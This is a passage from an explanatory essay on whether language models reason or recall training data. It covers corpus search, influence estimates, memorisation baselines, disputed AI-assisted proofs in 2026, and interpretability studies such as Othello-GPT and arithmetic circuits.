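| 8 | goat |
| 2 | goat and the dove and the goat |
| 4 | the dove and the goat |
| 7 | the goat |
| 1 | the goat and the dove and the goat |

All copies of a phrase end up next to each other, so both copies of "the goat" are in the bottom two rows. To find them, the program compares the phrase with the middle entry in the list to determine which half it must be in, then repeats this with that half. Searching a trillion tokens takes only about 40 steps, because 2<sup>40</sup> is about 1.1 trillion.

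OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, runs this kind of search on replies from the institute's open models. It marks long stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

Many phrases are common enough that people write them independently, so a match may be a coincidence. Finding no match rules out only a word-for-word copy, and most of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's training data were reworded.

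Word counts can also reveal a looser dependence on the corpus. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the written reasoning of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. At each step they took the 20 tokens the model ranked most likely and used infini-gram to count how often each one follows the same preceding words in the corpus. They then measured how closely the model's ranking agreed with the ranking by frequency. In one reply, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote "appearing 5 times". The agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and "appearing 5" is a frequent phrase in the corpus.

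They calculated similar scores for the words of the question and for earlier parts of the reply. The score for the immediately preceding words was the highest of the three for up to 67% of the wrong tokens. This does not mean that memory caused 67% of the errors, because one score will be the highest even if all three are low. A model trained to predict text will also tend to favour common phrases whether it is counting or guessing. But high scores helped identify the wrong tokens within a faulty step, which is some evidence that familiar phrases cause errors.

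### Which documents made a difference

Influence methods address the second part of the claim, whether the model used a document. They estimate how much more probable an answer would have become if a document had counted for slightly more in training. Let g<sub>a</sub> be the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise the log-probability of the answer fastest, and g<sub>d</sub> the same for the document. The estimate is

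influence = g<sub>a</sub><sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> g<sub>d</sub>

where H describes how strongly the rest of the training text resists a change in each direction. A document is influential if the change that makes it more probable also makes the answer more probable. It doesn't have to share any wording with the answer. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it.

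Laura Ruis and colleagues used such a method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) to rank five million pretraining documents by their influence on two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Half of their questions were factual, and the other half required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

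For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it appeared in 7.4% of cases for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The influential documents for the mathematical questions tended to show how to do the calculation, for example with a formula or code. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence other slope questions with different numbers.

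These results count against recall as an explanation of the mathematical answers. They also fit Spiesberger and colleagues' finding that training Olmo 3 on duplicates helped only when the duplicates could be solved in the same way. A sceptic can still say that the models imitate worked examples, but students who learn from a textbook do this too.

The evidence has gaps. Five million documents are a small part of a pretraining corpus, so the sample may have missed an influential document that contained the answer. The method also estimates the effect of giving a document slightly more or less weight in training, which may differ from the effect of removing it and training again. And the questions were much easier than the problems that recent models have solved.

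### What a model would have guessed anyway

When a model completes a passage from its training text word for word, it may have stored the passage, or the passage may have been easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by also testing the model on text it wasn't trained on. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. They gave the 32-billion-parameter version of the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate the continuation.

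With endings of ten tokens, the model reproduced the endings of 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of the unseen passages. Roughly a quarter of what looked like memory may therefore have been good prediction. With endings of 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the unseen ones. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

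The comparison is more informative when it uses the exact probability that the model gives to an ending. For a suspected passage s and N unseen passages, the researchers calculate

p(s) = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

If 4 of the 5,000 unseen passages score s or higher, then p(s) is 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. A researcher who flags only passages with values that low will wrongly flag about one in a thousand unseen passages. At this threshold, after subtracting the expected false alarms, the researchers found evidence of memorisation for 1.06% of the ten-token endings and 2.64% of the 50-token ones, which are harder to reproduce but provide better evidence.

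People who want to show that a model is reciting can easily claim too much without such a baseline. One published procedure searches for an unusual prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and treats finding one as a sign that the model memorized the sentence. The procedure finds such a prompt for the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". Cooper and colleagues found that it worked equally well for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended.

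People who want to show that a model is not reciting can also claim too much. For example, they might dismiss word-for-word completion as evidence of memorization because Morris and colleagues found that models also complete unseen passages. Cooper and colleagues reply that such studies overlooked near-copies of the "unseen" passages in the training data, and that completion is good evidence of memorization when its probability is well above the baseline. They add that a model may still have memorized a passage that falls below the threshold, since a different prompt might get the model to produce it.

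A model can also have memorized text that it would almost never output. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data and compared each with a later book by the same author. After removing quotations from older works, they used the highest probability the model gave any 50-token passage in the later book as the threshold for memorization in the earlier one. These thresholds were between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>. They are this small because each covers 50 tokens, and 10<sup>−21</sup> is an average probability of about 0.38 per token.

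Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, though only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Only one passage from *Killer Instinct*, another of the books, was above the threshold. A sceptic is therefore right that a model has memorised more than it visibly recites, but can't assume that it has memorised all its training text.

In a dispute about reasoning, the answer is often too short for this test. The word "three" is easy to predict whether or not a model has seen the dove puzzle. Researchers could instead measure the probability that the model assigns to the puzzle's full text and compare it with the probabilities for similar puzzles written after its training ended. If the dove puzzle was not unusually probable, they would have no evidence that the model had memorised it. If it was, they would still need to test the model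 on an altered version to learn whether it was using its memory to answer.

### Erdős problems, solved and unsolved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published papers with the solutions. His site had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers. The explanation that the answers were already in the literature was correct in this case, and anyone could confirm it by reading the papers.

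A later system, described in a May 2026 paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, solved nine previously unsolved Erdős problems (summarised in The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, 2026). The system proposed proofs and checked them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Lean confirms that a proof is correct but not that it is new, so someone still has to search the literature.

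How much we can conclude from a failed search for a source depends on the problem. If the problem is an obscure entry on a long list, few people may have looked for a solution, and an old paper may contain one under another name. An overlooked solution is much less likely for the unit distance problem, where a language model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made 80 years earlier and that many mathematicians had tried to settle.

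The comparison is easier when a problem has a numerical record to beat. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on 36 and slightly improved on it in 23. Published solutions could explain the matches but not the improvements, which beat all of them. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert might have obtained any one of these improvements with enough work, which makes each one less impressive but doesn't suggest that the system copied it.

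A model can itself search for earlier publications of its result. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August but made progress on a related question. The hypothesis says that a certain infinite set of a function's zeros all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. It built on earlier research, and downloaded 54 papers to check whether anybody had already published the result.

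### Ideas that may have come from a conversation

Those downloads show that a model can also get ideas from outside its training corpus. It can read papers while it works, and people can give it hints. Two disputes in 2026 were about such sources.

In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it does not train Claude on user transcripts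 and that its biology team cannot access them.

If both of Anthropic's statements are correct, the shared work did not reach the agents through training or through the company's biologists. The findings could still match because the two groups were looking for similar things in the DNA of the same organisms. Dated records of the agents' instructions would show how much people had guided them. Any arbitrary choices or mistakes that the two findings share would suggest a common source, because two groups that independently find the same enzyme are unlikely to make the same odd error in describing it.

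The second dispute was about the equations that describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting a method after it learned that he and Levent Alpöge were using it. OpenAI denied this, and Sébastien Bubeck said the company had not used the pair's prompts or proofs. The method came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so both teams could have taken it from them. If so, the similarity between the proofs is weak evidence that one team influenced the other.

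### The proofs of October and November 2026

On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Claude therefore did not copy OpenAI's proof, which was published ten days later.

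Copying is also an unlikely explanation here because many papers had assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a model that repeated what computer scientists usually write would have assumed it too. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so the necessary ideas may have been available for some time. But it is also much easier to simplify an existing proof than to find one for a claim that most people think is false.

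OpenAI released another proof on the same day, showing that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November, a committee of five outside experts, including Michael Douglas and David Gross, accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on. Their complaint supports the view that the model depended heavily on other people's ideas, but not that it found the finished proof somewhere, since the committee accepted the proof as new.

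On 20 November, Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis implies that the prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, two independently written programs checked the proof and found no errors. Within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues had used Claude to shorten it to about 76,000 lines.

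Someone looking for a hidden source might point to a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released the draft on the same day, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been studying it for months. There is no evidence that Claude had seen it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that readers reported problems in the draft within hours, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a distinct approach that is far from ready. Even if the draft had leaked into the training data, it would not have supplied a complete proof.

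The problem was also chosen before it was solved. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test more often than any other problem. If an AI company instead tries thousands of open problems and announces the ones it solves, some may have been easy or had forgotten solutions.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and does not suggest that the proof was in the training data. He argues that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and its library of over two million lines of mathematics. He adds that he has heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof.

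Marcus is probably right that this proof needed Alpöge, but it doesn't follow that models always need such guidance. Torres cites a report that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. Marcus also calls the proof inelegant because it runs to 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke and that the real figure is about 60,000.

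The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They hold that a proof should give people insight and understanding, which the Lean code does not. This is a claim about what mathematics is for, and it could be correct however Claude found the argument. A proof that Claude had copied from a clear textbook would satisfy them better.

None of these critics defends the strict recall hypothesis for the Riemann proof. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) chose the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* to mock the strict recall hypothesis, then had to add a note because readers thought he was belittling the models.

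### When only the ingredients were there

A more plausible deflationary claim is that the model recombined methods already in its training data. For the Riemann proof, the factual part of this claim is well supported. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) writes that on a very early reading the argument seems to use the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof includes a census of the published results that the Lean code uses.

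Alpöge traces the argument to one by Sergei Stepanov, which settled a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. One step of Stepanov's argument has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge looked for a substitute in theta lifts, a known operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. He was astonished when Claude proposed applying a chain of them whose length grows with the square root of the numbers under study. Stepanov's argument and theta lifts were already in the literature, and a search could test the claim that the chain was there too.

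The ingredients alone explain little about how a model found a proof. Suppose that a proof needs 30 results from a literature of 10,000. There are more than 10<sup>87</sup> ways to choose them, even ignoring how they fit together. A program trying a billion choices per second since the Big Bang would have tried only about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> by now. Lean can reject bad proofs, but it can't make a blind search of that size feasible, so something must have directed the model towards useful combinations.

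A sceptic can reply that the model learned from other proofs which methods tend to go together. This hypothesis predicts that models will do best where the literature already contains many similar combinations, and worst where a proof has to connect fields that nobody has connected before. As with the river puzzles, the sceptic would have to specify beforehand what counts as distant, in this case which fields count as connected.

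In September, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI to show that solutions of several fluid equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) explained that they had extended the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who build a solution by repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples that the slower motion amplifies. The earlier work on similar equations needed a rougher force. It is therefore fairly clear what the new proof added to what was already known, although the published account does not identify which additions came from the AI.

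Nearly all human mathematics uses known results and methods, so a model's use of them doesn't by itself make its discovery mere recombination. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he relied on Ken Ribet's proof that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and on many other people's methods. Mathematicians don't conclude that Wiles failed to reason, because choosing and adapting those methods was the hard part. The same standard should apply to a model unless there is evidence that it chose its methods in some less intelligent way.

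A better version of the objection is that people also invent new concepts, as Évariste Galois did when he studied equations through the symmetries of their solutions, and that perhaps models only combine what people have invented. Marcus's remark about new techniques hints at this. But he made it two days after the proof appeared, before anyone had digested it, and Torres mentions number theorists who were already discussing what its new ideas might lead to. This version of the objection will have failed if mathematicians come to use concepts that first appeared in AI proofs, which should be easier to judge in a few years.

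### What closed corpora hide

In 2025, Li and colleagues knew of only two model families, OLMo and Pythia, whose pretraining data was fully open and indexed for searching. The disputed discoveries came from other models, so outsiders can't search the training data for an earlier version of a proof, count how often two methods appear together, or rank documents by influence.

For a famous problem, the public record is a partial substitute. If anyone had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, number theorists would very probably have heard of it. The record is much less helpful for an obscure lemma, a forgotten thesis or a private document. Outsiders also can't independently verify that a company kept users' conversations out of training, so the CRISPR dispute depends heavily on Anthropic's word.

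A company could make many of these claims checkable without publishing its corpus. It could let independent auditors search the corpus for particular passages and report only whether they found them. It could give researchers the probabilities they need to compare a suspected source with unseen text, as Cooper and colleagues did with open models. It could also keep dated logs of the prompts, papers and web pages that a model received while it worked on a discovery.

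Even full access would not settle every case immediately, because finding a reworded source for a step in a proof requires understanding the step well enough to recognise it in other words. Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems, and it still reduces the main inequality in the Riemann proof to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

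## Looking inside the model for the mechanism

Searching the training corpus can show where an answer might have come from, but recall, cue-following and calculation happen inside the network and should each leave different traces there. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If it memorised that sentence, it need not represent Texas to answer. If it works the answer out, it should represent Texas internally, and replacing that representation with one of another state should change the answer.

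Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found a group of components that respond to Texas, suppressed it and activated the matching group for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". They also found signs of a shortcut that works alongside the two steps, so recall and inference can both contribute to one answer.

### Reading information out and changing it

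As a model processes text, each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change with the input. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. A linear probe only multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds them up, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small network.

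If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe may itself compute the fact from simpler information in the activations.

In an intervention, researchers change the model's activations and observe the effect on its output. They can set some activations to zero, replace them with values from another input, or shift them all in a chosen direction.

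*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the problem by imagining an unseen caller who keeps naming legal moves in your game of Othello. You find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the position on your board. Finding the grid is like probing. To learn whether the caller relies on the grid, you would have to swap a seed for one of the other kind and see whether the calls change.

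### A board that the network never saw

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of squares. The training data did not include the board or the rules. In new games, the move the model ranked as most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time.

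The researchers also trained a version after removing every game that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. It can't have recalled whole games it had never seen, though its training games may have reached some of the same positions by another route.

Linear probes that classified each board square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. Nonlinear probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time, so the 1.7% error rate depended on what the network had learned in training.

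Li and colleagues then changed the activations until the probe's output changed for one disc. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot. For the impossible positions, the model's predicted moves differed from the legal moves on the edited board by an average of 2.59 errors before the change and 0.06 after it. No training game could have contained those positions, so the model could not have recalled a memorized continuation.

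In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of the worry about nonlinear probes. They trained linear probes to distinguish "mine" from "yours", and these were over 99% accurate in the later layers. Earlier researchers had trained probes to distinguish black from white, but a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two.

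A later study, *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), tested whether the internal board depends on the names of the squares. The researchers trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the square names scrambled. The directions that encoded the two boards looked unrelated at first. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted the same way. When they fed the network an ordinary game and applied a single rotation to its activations, it produced almost perfect moves for the scrambled version. An explanation based on associations between particular tokens would not have predicted this.

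### Many small rules

Even if the network has an internal board, a deflationary account of how it fills in that board could still be right. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes one rule that Othello-GPT seems to follow: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, treat B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The report also lists 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and identifies 610 neurons (the network's individual units) that each detect a group of these patterns almost perfectly.

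In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found short rules that describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer reasonably well. They then disabled the neurons for one pattern that makes a given square legal. Outside the centre of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the square legal. The rules therefore identify neurons that affect the model's predictions, but other parts of the network must perform much of the same computation.

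The 1,036 patterns all follow from one sentence in the rules, so listing them supports the sceptic less than it seems to. If d squares lie beyond an empty square in some direction, a trapped line can have d − 1 possible lengths. Across all 64 squares, this gives 672 patterns along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, for a total of 1,036. A reader of the interim report made a similar point about a program that checks legal moves with a few loops. The processor running it carries out a long series of local checks, and if these all ran at once, they might look like unrelated rules. If a short description generates all the heuristics, they may amount to an algorithm.

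That defence works for the patterns that make moves legal. It works less well for the rule about A4, which is a guess that is often right but does not follow from the rules of Othello.

### How a model adds

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the mechanism that solves arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" in several models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They ran the model on a second problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied activations from that run into the first, one component at a time. The components that changed the answer most form what researchers call a circuit. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance by their measure. In the later layers, the circuit needed about 200 neurons per layer.

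Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes those answers more likely. Others respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. No single neuron picks out 158, but their combined effect raises its likelihood the most.

The researchers could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to some type of rule. They had drawn up the types after looking at how neurons respond, so this figure could just mean that the types were broad enough to fit most neurons. Better evidence is that disabling the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the sums that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced accuracy on other sums by less.

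The details of the account could also be tested, and one turned out to be wrong. The researchers had suspected that the model might fail when too few heuristics applied to a sum, but more applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right. On the sums it got wrong, the heuristics gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

At least for these models, this deflationary explanation fits the evidence better than the hypothesis that the model stores every sum or the hypothesis that it uses a general method like the one children learn. The researchers caution that these models read a number like 226 as a single token, so a model that reads each digit separately might add differently.

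Their explanation also shows how long a "simple mechanism" can be when written out in full. There are 501,501 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 upwards with a result of at most 1,000, and a lookup table needs an entry for each. The list of important neurons has only 3,200 entries, but each takes longer to state than a sum, and the list gives some wrong answers. The method taught in school is much shorter than either. Subtraction, multiplication and division need further lists, because about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. Although the explanation is long, it is testable, because it implies which sums the model will do worse on when someone disables a given neuron.

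Lindsey and colleagues traced a more orderly process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92, and another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95.

This is close to the halfway method of addition imagined earlier in the discussion of lookup tables. It works only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 92 would give the correct answer, 95, but an estimate of 88 would give 85. If this is the whole method, wrong answers should tend to end in the right digit and be off by a multiple of ten.

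The component for 6 and 9 is an entry in a small memorised table, but the model uses it well beyond written sums. For instance, it is active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded around 1960, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the component with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. In this case the model recalls a fact as one step of a calculation, much as people do, so evidence of recall isn't evidence against calculation.

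When someone asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its own method is therefore weak evidence for either side.

### Good orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict accurately without having learned the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions in new systems had an R<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

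Newton's law says that the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to their masses and inversely proportional to the square of their distance:

F ∝ m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> / r<sup>2</sup>

The researchers trained the network a little further on examples of the correct forces, then looked at how it predicted the rest. They call this an "inductive bias probe", though it examines behaviour and doesn't read activations. They chose it because an ordinary probe may find many facts in a network's activations but can't show which of them the network would use on a new task.

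The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. When the program analysed the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, it found Newton's law every time.

The network does fail, but the five formulas don't necessarily correspond to five laws inside it. A program that searches for formulas will return one even if the network's predictions are mostly noise, and it will overfit the noise differently in each sample. Vafa and colleagues sometimes write that the network recovers a different law for each sample, and sometimes make the more cautious claim that it extrapolates as if it did.

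They found something similar in Othello. When they trained a network to output the full board, it often got discs wrong, yet the mistaken board usually allowed the same moves as the real one. The network seems to have kept as much of the board as was needed to predict legal moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the way Vafa's group presented the data caused much of the trouble with orbits. That group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Linear probes then recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit (R<sup>2</sup> about 0.998) when the network was given 100 earlier positions, and the force (R<sup>2</sup> about 0.999) when it was given only two.

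The first network may therefore have learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. That is a compact and accurate theory, so failing to find Newton's law in a network does not mean that it has learned only special cases.

The evidence for Newton's law in the second network is weaker than 0.999 suggests. Over short time steps, the force on a planet is nearly proportional to

r<sub>i+1</sub> − 2r<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>i−1</sub>

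where r<sub>i</sub> is its position at step i. Any network that accurately predicts the next position from the last two can yield the force's horizontal and vertical parts as a fixed sum of its prediction and its inputs. Even in the network that seemed to fit ellipses, probes for the force reached about 0.9. A better test would change the supposed force inside the network and check whether the predicted planet swerves accordingly.

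### One direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a general difference between reasoning and recall. They had GPT-4o score questions by how much reasoning they require, and added arithmetic problems to one group and factual questions to the other. For a given layer, they calculated

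r = average activations on reasoning questions − average activations on recall questions

They then changed a model's activations from h to h + αr. A positive α pushes the activations towards the reasoning group, and a negative α pushes them towards the recall group.

The direction separated the groups in four families of models, across subjects and languages. Pushing the models towards the group that matched each kind of question raised scores by 0 to 15.5 percentage points. In one example, a model had to give the speed of a sound wave after its frequency quadrupled. It first calculated that the speed would fall to a quarter. When pushed towards recall, it correctly answered that the speed of sound does not depend on frequency.

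The most relevant result comes from comparing GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, with GSM-Symbolic, an altered version of it. Pushing models towards recall lowered their scores more on the altered problems than on the originals, and a slight push raised scores on the originals a little. We would expect this if the models had memorised some of the original answers.

But any two groups of questions will differ in their average activations, so subtracting one average from the other always produces some direction. GPT-4o's scores describe what a question seems to require, which may differ from how the model answered it. The direction might partly represent whether a question is a calculation. The interventions make it likely that the difference affects the answers, but they don't show that the model has two separate mechanisms.

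Activations along the direction shifted gradually as GPT-4o's scores rose, rather than switching between two states, and programming problems fell near the middle. The study suggests that questions models answer mostly from memory differ in degree from questions that need more processing. It doesn't establish that the extra processing is reasoning in any stricter sense, and it covers only fairly small models giving short answers.

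### "Just more pattern matching"

A sceptic can respond to any of these findings by saying that the circuit is just more pattern matching. Every neuron responds to some pattern in its inputs, so in this sense the reply is always true, and no finding could contradict it.

Evidence from inside a model can count against the sceptic's claim if "pattern matching" rules out something specific. If the claim is that models only retrieve stored answers, the swap from Texas to California and the impossible Othello positions are evidence against it for those tasks.

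If "only pattern matching" means that networks never look ahead, then *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, provides evidence against it. The chess program Leela represents the best future moves internally, and in some positions its choice depends heavily on them. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude wrote rhyming couplets. Before Claude began the second line, components for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active. The researchers could change the line's last word by suppressing these components and activating one for "green", but only if they did so at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

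If "only pattern matching" means that models lack a general rule for addition, the evidence so far supports it. Nikankin and colleagues found large numbers of narrow rules in Llama. Finding a component that handled carrying for any digits, and whose removal made the model get every sum with a carry wrong, would have counted against the claim.

People who credit models with reasoning can stretch their explanations too. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) counts a network as implementing an algorithm only if parts of the network correspond to the algorithm's steps and changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching step. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. An enthusiast who allows any translation could find a reasoning procedure in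 any network, just as a sceptic with a free choice of corpus can explain any answer by recall. Researchers usually restrict themselves to linear translations, but there is no agreed principle for how much complexity to allow.

Even good methods explain only part of what large models do. The method behind the Claude findings, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with a more readable approximation and traces that instead, so Lindsey and colleagues checked their findings by intervening in the original model. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The prompts they could explain may also be the ones with the tidiest mechanisms. Much of what happens on the others could be messy heuristics or more elaborate inference, so it can't yet be used as evidence for either side.

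## What sceptics and their opponents should commit to in advance

Tests of language models rarely settle arguments, because few people say beforehand what result would change their minds. Critics usually direct this complaint at sceptics who explain away every success, but people who credit models with reasoning can explain away every failure just as easily.

### The mimicry trap

Gilestro calls the sceptics' version of this fault the mimicry trap. It combines a prior belief that some kind of being lacks an ability, behaviour that would be evidence of the ability in anyone else, and a readiness to reclassify any such behaviour.

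Gilestro takes one of his examples from history. In 1772, eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young woman, to find out whether she had written her poems, and concluded that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but "could not produce a poet". No further poem could have changed his mind, because he accepted that the poems existed and denied only that their author was a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the arguments, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no parallel in disputes about software.

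Gilestro offers seven tests for recognising the trap. Three concern the structure of a position, and failing any one is enough for the diagnosis. A position fails if its defenders can't name evidence that would change their minds, if they say that a system lacks some essence nobody can observe, or if they draw their conclusion entirely from what kind of thing the system is. The other four tests describe moves that are sometimes right: holding machines to a standard that people don't have to meet, dropping a criterion once a machine has met it, objecting to how a system works rather than what it does, and treating learning from examples as a disqualification. He counts these against sceptics only when they make such moves wholesale.

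He condenses the structural tests into one challenge. Suppose models keep improving as they have for the past five years, until they match or exceed human experts on unfamiliar problems. At what point would the sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? The sceptic has to answer with a test that someone could run and a measurable result that would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. The sceptic also has to give this answer before the evidence arrives, and accept the outcome.

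Gilestro thinks the philosopher Luciano Floridi fails this challenge most completely. As Gilestro reconstructs it, Floridi's argument is that intelligence requires processing meanings, and language models process only the formal structure of text, so they lack intelligence. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is as untestable as the conclusion unless some observation could show that a model does process meanings. Gilestro says he would withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender supplied such a test.

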